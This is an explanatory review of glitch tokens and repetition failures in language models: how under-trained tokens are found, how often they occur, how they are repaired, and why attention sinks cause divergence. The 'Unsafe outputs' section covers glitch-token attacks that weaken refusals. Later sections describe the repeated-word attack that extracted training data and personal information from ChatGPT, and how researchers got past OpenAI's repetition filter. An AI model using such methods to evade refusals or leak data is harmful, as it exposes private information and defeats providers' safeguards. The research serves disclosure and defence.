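A model often gets a glitch token wrong when it has to use the string itself, but a glitch token in passing text mostly does no harm. When three models answered questions about the words around a glitch token, they got 87% to 92% right, and replacing the token changed these scores by at most 0.2 percentage points. In standard benchmarks, glitch tokens appear in 1.9% of questions on average, though the share is 7.6% for the coding benchmark. Tang and colleagues were able to replace the token in 489 cases, and only seven answers changed between right and wrong.

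### Newer vocabularies

Developers reuse tokenizers in later models, which inherit any faults. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) points out that odd entries become fixed in the vocabulary and carry over into training and deployment, and that developers seldom identify the under-trained ones. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, whose tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 201,088 tokens. GPT-5 uses the same family of tokens, so outsiders can use the gpt-oss weights to find strings that GPT-5 might mishandle.

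About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very small embeddings, which suggests they never occurred in training. Almost all are reserved tokens or single bytes. Unlike in GPT-J, few strings a user could type seem to have gone completely unseen.

Strings that the models have seen only a few times still cause errors. When GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to reproduce it. This is a milder error than interpreting " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

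The vocabulary also contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 and gpt-oss could translate only some of 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, translated all of them, so the phrases aren't too obscure for a language model. The GPT models tended to do better on phrases with more GitHub search results (a correlation of 0.45), so they may have encountered the phrases there. It's unclear why these embeddings are so large, since weight decay should have made rarely used ones small.

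People now also use "glitch" for faults that may have nothing to do with rare tokens. Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite a user report for each. The GPT-6 report's title describes an endless repetition loop, and the Claude report's title mentions only "glitch text". Either fault could occur with common tokens.

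## How are under-trained tokens found and repaired?

A model's vocabulary is finite, so anyone with a copy of the model can test every token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did this for five models in *GlitchProber* (2024), using two graphics processors. The search took about 10 hours for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B and 60 hours for the 256,000 tokens of Gemma 2B. A developer can run such a search, but repeating it for every new version of a model is slow. Most methods therefore shortlist suspicious tokens and test only those.

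### A shortlist from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo first examine the tokenizer alone to identify partial characters, unreachable tokens, and special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text. They then exclude partial characters and unreachable tokens from the search because a program can't easily write a test prompt that contains them. The tokenizer check revealed that over 1,400 emoji tokens Cohere had added to Command R by hand were unreachable. It also revealed a similar fault with HTML tags in Gemma, which Google fixed after Land and Bartolo reported it.

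Next, they use embeddings to rank the remaining tokens. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they use the norm, or length, of each input embedding. Weight decay usually shrinks embeddings that training never updates, so tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most likely to be under-trained.

If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, they look at direction instead, since training pushes all unused tokens the same way. They first collect n tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, and average their embeddings:

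u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and the embedding of every token i:

d(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ × ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the embedding and u point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if u is (3, 4), an embedding of (6, 8) has a distance of 0 even though it is twice as long, while (4, −3) has a distance of 1. Tokens with smaller distances are more likely to be under-trained.

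Finally, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three repetitive prompts: one shows a string being copied many times, one asks what the string means, and one repeats it. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the tested token counts as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% at all nine positions.

Land and Bartolo checked the shortlist on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The embedding scores correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The shortlist, which was the top 2% ranked by input embeddings, contained 175 of these, so testing only the shortlist would have found 92% of them. About one in six tokens on the shortlist was under-trained, compared with one in 3,000 of the rest.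 Shortlists based on output embeddings contained slightly more of the confirmed tokens, 177 to 179.

A 2% shortlist is probably too short for some models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed the test, so many tokens just below the cut-off would probably fail too.

The prompts can also give false alarms. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start-of-text marker a probability of about one in 100 million, although the embeddings show that the marker was present in training. The probability is low because the model receives this marker as input but never has to output it.

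The ranking requires the model's weights, so Land and Bartolo found candidates for closed models in other ways. Several open models share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so under-trained tokens in the open models are good candidates for the closed ones. For Claude 2, whose tokenizer Anthropic had published, they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer.

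### Searching for other glitch tokens

A model can mishandle a token whose embedding looks normal, so other researchers have tried different signals. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced *GlitchHunter*, a tool that still uses embeddings but looks for clusters of similar ones. Its developers report that it finds 63.20% of glitch tokens on average, but it found only 26.52% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their own set of five models.

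Zhang and colleagues search for glitch tokens using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They prompt the model to repeat a random 10% of its vocabulary and record the activations in its later layers. They then compress each record to 75 numbers and train a classifier to separate the tokens the model repeats correctly from those it doesn't, which are the glitch tokens. The classifier screens the rest of the vocabulary, and each token it flags is checked by prompting the model to repeat it. This finds 64.47% of the glitch tokens in an average of 89 minutes, compared with 27 hours for a full search. Zhang and colleagues also report no false alarms, but the final check guarantees that because it is the same test that defines a glitch token.

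Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for uncertainty. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token t and supplies the start of the answer, so that the next token should be t itself. They then compute the entropy of the model's prediction:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. The entropy is 0 if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and about 6.9 if it spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 tokens.

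Computing this for the whole vocabulary would be as slow as testing every token, so Wu and colleagues search a small neighbourhood at a time. They start from one token, c, and find the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. The gradient of the entropy at c, written ∇H(c), shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly, which gives an estimate for each neighbour:

H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c)

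The estimate is reliable only close to c, so they keep the neighbourhood small. They test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, and the one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next c. They count a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it on all three of their prompts.

Among the first 2,000 tokens that each method picked, the entropy search found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for *GlitchHunter*. Its advantage over Land and Bartolo's method varied a lot between models. It found 532 glitch tokens against 186 in Llama 2, but slightly fewer in Qwen2.5 (1,839 against 1,893). It may also miss tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence, as ChatGPT did with " TheNitromeFan", because a consistent wrong answer can have very low entropy.

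### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Land and Bartolo found that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues classified between 11.86% (Qwen3.8 27B) and 19.50% (Mistral 7B) of tokens as glitch tokens, but the two results can both be right because they count different things.

Tang and colleagues' three tasks (repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters) come from GlitchQuiz, a test in the same group's earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A token counts as a glitch if the model gives even one wrong answer.

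*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives examples of all three errors from DeepSeek-V3, a 685-billion-parameter model. The model repeated "Azalera" as "saysay", spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e", and gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3 instead of 9.

Counting characters is an obvious suspect for the high figures, since language models often miscount letters in ordinary words. Tang and colleagues recounted their glitch tokens without it, which gives these shares of each vocabulary:

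| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Average of ten models | 8.1% | 11.6% | 14.9% |

Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, fail only the counting task. Counting therefore raises the glitch-token rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, and spelling raises it by about as much. The repetition task alone still gives a rate of 8.1%, eight times the upper end of Land and Bartolo's usual range.

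Most of the remaining gap arises because Land and Bartolo's test requires a worse failure than Tang and colleagues' repetition task. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, it will write the wrong token and fail the repetition task, but it will pass Land and Bartolo's test because 30% is far above their 1% threshold. Land and Bartolo also take the best result from three prompts, while Tang and colleagues use only one.

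Four counts for Llama 2 7B show how much the definition matters. All of them use repetition:

| Count by | What makes a token count | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% on all three prompts, among the 639 most suspicious tokens | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong on all three prompts, among the first 2,000 candidates | 532 | 1.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | Wrong on one prompt that includes the start of the answer | 4,743 | 15% |
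| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong on one prompt | 6,425 | 20% |

The last three used the chat version of the model. The first two counts are minimums because they cover only a shortlist, but the shortlist isn't the main reason Land and Bartolo's figures are low. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, only 0.4% of the tokens failed.

The last two rows differ by a quarter even though the model had to repeat a token once in both tests. Fan and colleagues first removed 229 special, undecodable or unreachable tokens, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the wording of the prompts, since supplying the start of the answer makes the task easier.

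Land and Bartolo's figure is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens hardly appear in a model's training data. The higher figures are more useful to someone who needs a model to copy strings exactly, but many of the tokens they include may be fairly common in that data.

### Repairs inside the model

A vocabulary is easiest to fix before the main training run. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, check it for unreachable tokens, and look for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

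A trained model can be repaired by training it further on the tokens it gets wrong, but this can damage its other abilities. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of repetition, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Its success rate at writing short programs fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned five models in a similar way and found less damage. The average MMLU score fell by less than two points, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 31.4% to 25.5%.

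Researchers have since tried more targeted repairs. Zhang and colleagues' GlitchProber, which also detects glitch tokens, corrects activations while the model is running. It finds neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and neurons that are inactive for all of them. When a glitch token appears, it raises the first group's activations and reduces the second group's. In Llama 2, it adjusts layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective. These corrections make the activations more like those of an average normal token, but they don't add information about which token is in the input, which may be why many tokens remain broken.

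*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* introduced GlitchEdit, which changes a glitch token's embedding without training. Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with a version of GlitchEdit that mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries proportions in steps of 10%, and keeps the original if no mixture passes a behavioural test. The edit doesn't slow the model down afterwards. The neighbours could give the token a plausible meaning, but their embeddings are unlikely to contain its exact spelling.

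GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained component, called an adapter, to the later layers. For a weight matrix W, the repaired model uses

W′ = W + λ × (α/r) × AB

where A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed. Fan and colleagues set both r, the width of these matrices, and the scaling factor α to 4, so the adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. The original model therefore handles all other inputs, which avoids most of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning causes. When a glitch token does appear, however, the adapter affects the whole prompt.

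### Replacing a glitch token with other tokens

All three repairs need access to the model's internals. Tang and colleagues instead change how the tokenizer splits the text, since models can usually process a word correctly even when it is split in an unusual way.

The simplest way to stop the tokenizer from producing a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, which leaves the text in smaller pieces. But this can also break normal tokens, because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8 27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the test on a word it used to handle correctly.

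Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge rule for every glitch token in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Since normal tokens outnumber glitch tokens almost five to one, the deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, raising the share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8 27B, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Deleting earlier merge rules as well broke even more normal tokens.

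GlitchPatch avoids this by leaving the merge rules unchanged. The tokenizer splits the text as usual, and a lookup table then replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" stays whole because the tokenizer has already built it before the replacement.

The difficult part is choosing the replacement, because there may be dozens of ways to spell a string with normal tokens. GlitchPatch estimates how reliable each option is from the tokens and neighbouring pairs in it. It then gives the best eight a fuller evaluation. Each must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. Twelve more tests decide its score:

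U = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8

P is the number of these tests the model passes with the original glitch token. F is the number of failures the replacement fixes, R is the number of passes it turns into failures, and A is the number of tokens it adds.

Take the glitch token "fortawesome" again. Suppose, for illustration, that the model passes four of the twelve tests with the original token and that there are two possible replacements:

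- **"fort" + "awesome"** fixes seven of the eight failures, breaks nothing, and adds one token. Its score is 7/12 − 0 − 0.0025, or about 0.58.
- **"for" + "taw" + "esome"** fixes all eight failures but breaks one test that the model used to pass, and it adds two tokens. Its score is 8/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.005, or about 0.16.

GlitchPatch chooses the first, but keeps the original token unless this choice scores above 0.05 and passes four further tests. The user's text doesn't change, and no space is added between "fort" and "awesome", but the model now receives two well-trained tokens. In Tang and colleagues' actual example, the repaired model correctly describes the icon library.

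GlitchPatch's search accounts for much of its benefit. Tang and colleagues fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in three models by replacing each one with the two pieces from its last merge, while GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same models.

In Qwen3.8 27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no replacement because they are single bytes or short units that normal tokens can't spell. The replacement table works for only one version of a model, so a provider has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding it takes between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. Using the table adds less than 0.1% to the average response time if one request in ten contains a glitch token.

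### Comparing the repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four repairs on ten models. They counted a token as fixed if the model passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks after the repair:

| Repair | What it changes | Rate in its developers' paper | Mean rate in Tang and colleagues' comparison | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 50.06% | 24.63% | 0.024% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | – | 58.39% | 0.012% |
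| GlitchCleaner | Gated adapter | 86.88% | 70.73% | 0.046% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 85.10% | 0% |

The zero for GlitchPatch follows from its design, since a normal token is never in the lookup table.

There doesn't seem to be an independent comparison of the four repairs. GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch come from overlapping groups of researchers, who therefore had a stake in two of the four. Fan and colleagues also competed with GlitchProber, but they took its repair rates from Zhang and colleagues' paper instead of measuring them again.

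The choice of models explains only some of the differences. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repairs 95.09% of glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter on the same glitch tokens and types of prompt that they used to test it, so it could have partly memorised the answers. The stricter definition in the comparison matters less. If only repetition counts, GlitchCleaner's average is still 68.3%, and the four repairs rank in the same order.

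GlitchPatch may have an advantage in the final test because it chooses replacements using the same three kinds of task, though with different wording. The everyday tasks described earlier (answering questions, copying sentences and completing code) are a fairer test. GlitchPatch still comes first on these, with an average accuracy of 67.8%. GlitchCleaner reaches 57.9%, GlitchEdit 51.9% and GlitchProber 46.8%. Even with GlitchPatch, about a third of the answers are wrong.

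Estimates of how much GlitchProber slows a model also conflict. Tang and colleagues found that it made responses about 9% slower. Fan and colleagues found that a simple version of it reduced Llama 2's output from 66 tokens per second to 12.

### Unsafe outputs

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues used simple attacks with glitch tokens and found that an average of 96.36% of outputs were unsafe. After repair with GlitchEdit, the rate fell to 2.87%. The attacks also transferred between model families and worked on commercial systems and moderation tools. Tang and colleagues informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

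The starting rate was much lower in the GlitchPatch test. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests.

| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
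| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The most likely reason for the gap between 96.36% and 23.4% is the choice of tokens, although the two papers also tested different sets of models. A random glitch token may only cause the model to miscount the token's letters, and there is little reason to expect such a token to affect refusals, whereas an attacker would look for tokens that do. The 23.4% is therefore closer to the risk from an arbitrary glitch token, and the 96.36% is closer to the risk from a deliberate attack.

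Glitch tokens may not explain all of the 23.4% compliance rate, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests in plain English too. But GlitchPatch leaves the text of each request unchanged, so the drop of 17.3 percentage points must come from how the tokenizer splits it. The drop is therefore better evidence than the starting rate that glitch tokens weaken refusals.

The smaller differences between repairs are less certain because the outputs were judged by another language model, which agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 examples. GlitchPatch's lead over GlitchEdit, 6.1% against 8.8%, could partly reflect errors by the judge.

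## Why do models fail on long repetition?

Long repetition can make a model fail even on tokens it has learned well. The best-supported explanation is that, after enough copies of a word, a model processes the later copies almost as if they were the first token of a text, which it handles differently from other tokens. This helps explain why models stop following their instructions, but not why they sometimes output training data instead.

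### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

The failure became widely known in November 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. Most of it was nonsense, but some passages were exact copies of pretraining data.

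Queries costing $200 produced over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest with more than 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code and website terms of service. Of 15,000 outputs examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so Nasr and colleagues searched nine terabytes of text combined from four public training collections. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. In a check on recent news articles, chance overlaps never exceeded 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled this length to be safe. The method misses a lot of memorised text. Of 494 outputs, they found 150 by searching the web by hand, but only 70 in the nine terabytes.

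With ordinary prompts, about 0.02% of the tokens that ChatGPT produced were in such copied passages. The repeated-word attack raised this about 150-fold, to roughly 3%. In the strongest configuration it was over 5%, according to a summary of the attack quoted in *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (Schneier, 2023).

Training ChatGPT to hold conversations had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages that the model had reproduced and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for chat completed 75%.

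Repeating "company" produced 164 times as much memorised text as repeating "know", partly because words differ in how often they cause divergence and partly because they differ in how much of the text that follows is memorised. Only single-token words worked. After the sister model had written a single-token word 250 times, the probability of another copy fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand copies.

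### OpenAI's filters and later models

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. By then, OpenAI had begun blocking prompts that contained many copies of one token. ChatGPT also began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* (2023).

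These measures block certain requests but do not change the model. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report in *Bye Bye Bye* that in January 2024 they got past the filter with prompts that repeated a two-token phrase thousands of times, and that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverged. Five days after they reported the problem, OpenAI's filter was also blocking repeated phrases.

Their evidence of memorisation is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. GPT-3.5 produced text from a software manual, but the longest exact match was 43 tokens, short of the 50-token standard. GPT-4 produced a Bible passage close but not identical to a published translation.

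Two-token phrases caused divergence when Breitenbach and Wood put the copies in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues found that such phrases never caused divergence, but they mostly asked the model to write the copies itself. When Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to write a two-token phrase forever, it kept repeating the phrase, as the earlier results would suggest.

Later models still diverge. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes a test of 3,750 prompts that repeated 125 different single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Gemini 2.0 models. Only about 0.2% of the diverged outputs matched training data, and the developers found no personal information in any memorised output from either generation. When a model didn't diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the request. Comparable figures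 don't seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026.

### Attention sinks

The explanation for divergence starts with how models process normal text. At every position, a model's attention weights must add up to one, even if no earlier token is useful. Most models learn to put the surplus weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. It does little harm because its value vector is small, so it adds little to the weighted sum.

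Developers don't build sinks in deliberately. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained a small model and saw one appear after between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. They also measured how common sinks are in larger models. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. They tested natural text, random tokens, and a single token repeated from start to finish:

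| Model | Heads with a sink, natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |

Rarity alone can't explain the effect of repetition, because random sequences are just as absent from training text, yet most of the sinks remain when a model processes random ones.

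Attention takes a weighted average of values from the tokens in a text, and when those values are all the same, the weights make no difference. For example, 0.7v + 0.3v is v, and so is 0.2v + 0.8v. In a text that consists of one repeated token, every copy therefore comes out of the first layer identical to the first, and the same happens in every later layer. All the copies end up with the unusually large internal values that normally mark out the first token, so they share the attention it would have received.

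This argument holds for models that use a token's position only to adjust the attention weights, as Llama and Mistral do. GPT-2 adds position information to the embeddings, so copies of a token differ from the start, which is probably why most of its sinks survive. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repeated tokens also become almost indistinguishable inside Qwen3-4B, a newer model.

### How later copies come to look like the first token

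Real prompts usually contain an instruction before the repeated word, so the copies aren't exactly identical to a first token. Yona and colleagues worked out what happens in this case, mainly by studying Llama 2 7B:

1. **The first attention layer marks the first token.** Its heads tend to give weight to any token other than the current one. But a model can't look ahead, so the first token can only attend to itself. This gives it a distinctive output, which a single neuron can separate perfectly from the outputs of later tokens. In effect, the layer detects a token that stands alone.
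2. **A few neurons amplify the mark.** In Llama 2, two neurons in the second layer respond to it by adding very large values to the token's internal representation.
3. **The token becomes a sink.** Heads in later layers give it a large share of their attention.
4. **A long run sets off the same process.** A late copy of a repeated word has almost nothing to attend to except other copies of itself. The first layer's output is then nearly the same as for a token that stands alone, so the neurons amplify the copy too.

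The model now has many sinks in the middle of its input, and they disrupt its normal processing. Yona and colleagues tested the role of the neurons by switching them off, and the large values shrank for both the real first token and the repeated words.

They also proved a theorem about the general case. Suppose that a prompt has a fixed number of tokens, k, followed by n copies of one token. As n grows, the model's internal representation of the last copy gets closer and closer to the one it would have if that token were the entire input. After the attention step of the first layer, the difference between the two is at most

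2 × r × k × e^δ / n

where r is the size of the largest value and δ is a constant that depends on how unevenly the model can distribute its attention. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. The proof then extends the result through all the layers.

If a model attends equally to every token, 20 tokens of instructions followed by 4,000 copies of a word receive 20/4,020 of the attention weight, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% goes to identical values, so the attention output is almost what the word would produce alone. With only 100 copies, the instructions would receive 17%. Real attention is uneven, and if each instruction token received ten times as much weight as a copy, it would take about 40,000 copies to reduce the instructions' share to 0.5%.

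The theorem guarantees only what happens eventually, but in practice the effect often appears before a model's context window runs out. Yona and colleagues needed about 450 copies to create false sinks in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The theorem also suggests why a long run can keep a model from using the text before it. Breitenbach and Wood put 16,000 copies of a common word between two questions. GPT-3.5 did not respond to the first question and then repeated a single sentence until it reached its length limit.

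### A more general account

Parts of this explanation apply only to Llama 2. Yona and colleagues didn't find the same behaviour in the first attention layer of the other models. Even in Llama 2, some words, such as "dust", never became sinks.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, propose a simpler trigger that doesn't depend on heads preferring other tokens. They argue that a token tends to become a sink when its attention output contains only one value vector. The first token always meets this condition, and so does every token in a text that repeats a single token.

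To test this, they took ordinary text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2 7B. In Mistral 7B it rose only from 4% to 15%.

Kiya and colleagues also tested repeated tokens in sequences of 64. In Llama 3.2 3B, a single different token at the start stopped the later copies from developing the large internal values. This fits Yona and colleagues' results, because if one different token can prevent these values in a short sequence, it should take hundreds or thousands of copies to outweigh a whole instruction. However, only three of the five models behaved this way consistently. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens chosen.

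### Blocking the false sinks

If a few neurons create the false sinks, a small change to those neurons should prevent the sinks from forming. Yona and colleagues read a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the input, which is normally not a sink, and set the neuron's activity at every later position to that value. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one.

The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points:

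| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That is fair for the two Llama models, except for Llama 1's drop on TruthfulQA. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, though never by much more than a point. The table doesn't include Llama 3.

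There is less evidence that the patch prevents divergence. Yona and colleagues give examples in which a patched model keeps repeating a word instead of diverging, but they don't measure how often the patch works. In one example without the patch, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem" and produced a passage about the United States in the 19th century that became repetitive.

Another option is to reject prompts that contain long repetitions, as OpenAI did, but a filter for repetition alone would miss other inputs that activate the same sink neurons. In Llama 2, different attention heads handle different groups of tokens, and Yona and colleagues found that combining different tokens from one group can activate these neurons. They didn't measure how often such inputs cause divergence or leaks, so the practical risk is unclear.

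### Why does memorised text come out?

Yona and colleagues say they can't explain why false sinks lead to leaks of training data. Their example of a possible leak is ambiguous. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia 12B wrote about 3D printing in words that resemble a web page in its training data, but because the output is a paraphrase, it would fail Nasr and colleagues' test.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that repetition acts as a reset. During pretraining, developers join documents with a special marker between them, so models learn to ignore everything before a marker. In Llama 1 7B, the internal state at a repeated token came to resemble the state at the marker that opens a text. A chat model in that state might ignore the conversation and begin a new document, as it did in pretraining.

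The theorem supports a version of this idea in which the last copy comes to resemble a text that starts with the repeated word, rather than a blank page. The word should therefore still influence what follows, and it often does. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, prompts with "book" or "poem" led to passages from novels and complete poems. The software manual that Breitenbach and Wood obtained was for a program named in their repeated phrase.

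A reset can't be the whole explanation. Llama 1 also diverges, but Nasr and colleagues didn't see it recite training data. ChatGPT's sister model, which was not tuned for chat, produced memorised text at a rate of only about 0.85% when prompted with random snippets, a third of ChatGPT's rate under attack. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which would make it memorise more. This might explain why ChatGPT leaks more than Llama, but it would probably apply to the sister model too.

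*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that when a model diverges and then recites memorised text, its uncertainty about the next token tends to be high for several tokens beforehand. The paper used this pattern to design inputs that make a model uncertain, and these also extracted training data. High uncertainty may help to bring out memorised text, but it doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't explain why an uncertain model would produce a memorised passage.

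### Errors after only a few copies

Models make mistakes on repetitions much too short to create false sinks. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list of ten copies. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

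The models that failed seemed to represent the correct count internally. Venkatesh fitted a linear formula to each layer's internal values and recovered the correct count almost perfectly from most layers. But near the end of the network, one block of neurons pushed the model towards a fixed wrong answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading candidate changed from 12 to 8 at this block, whether the list had 8 words or 15.

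The formula may have measured the length of the list rather than the count, because the two were always the same in the lists used to fit it. A model can encode a list's length without counting anything.

The evidence that the late block contributes to the error is stronger. When Venkatesh removed it from Llama 3.2 1B, the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words changed from 8 to 16, which is still wrong. When he replaced the block's output in the 3B model with its average output for lists of different words, the answers for all six list lengths he tested were within one of the correct count. Separating the words with commas also corrected the 3B model's answer, but not the 1B model's.

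Venkatesh rules out attention sinks as the cause of these errors, because the models spread their attention almost evenly over the copies. Yona and colleagues needed at least 450 copies to create a false sink, whereas Venkatesh's main test used ten copies and his longest lists had 40. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and the two studies seem to describe different failures.

A third effect depends on where the model makes its prediction. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 models up to 30 copies of a word and measured how likely they were to produce it again. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with each added copy and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models Wang tested this way. But when a new sentence followed the copies, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, it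 peaked at 22% after three copies and had fallen to 6.5% after 30.

Wang's main statistic exaggerates how consistently a word's probability falls after many copies. For each word, it compares the probability after 30 copies with the highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, so the result can never show an increase. The average curves are better evidence, and in 12 of the 13 models they peaked before 30 copies.

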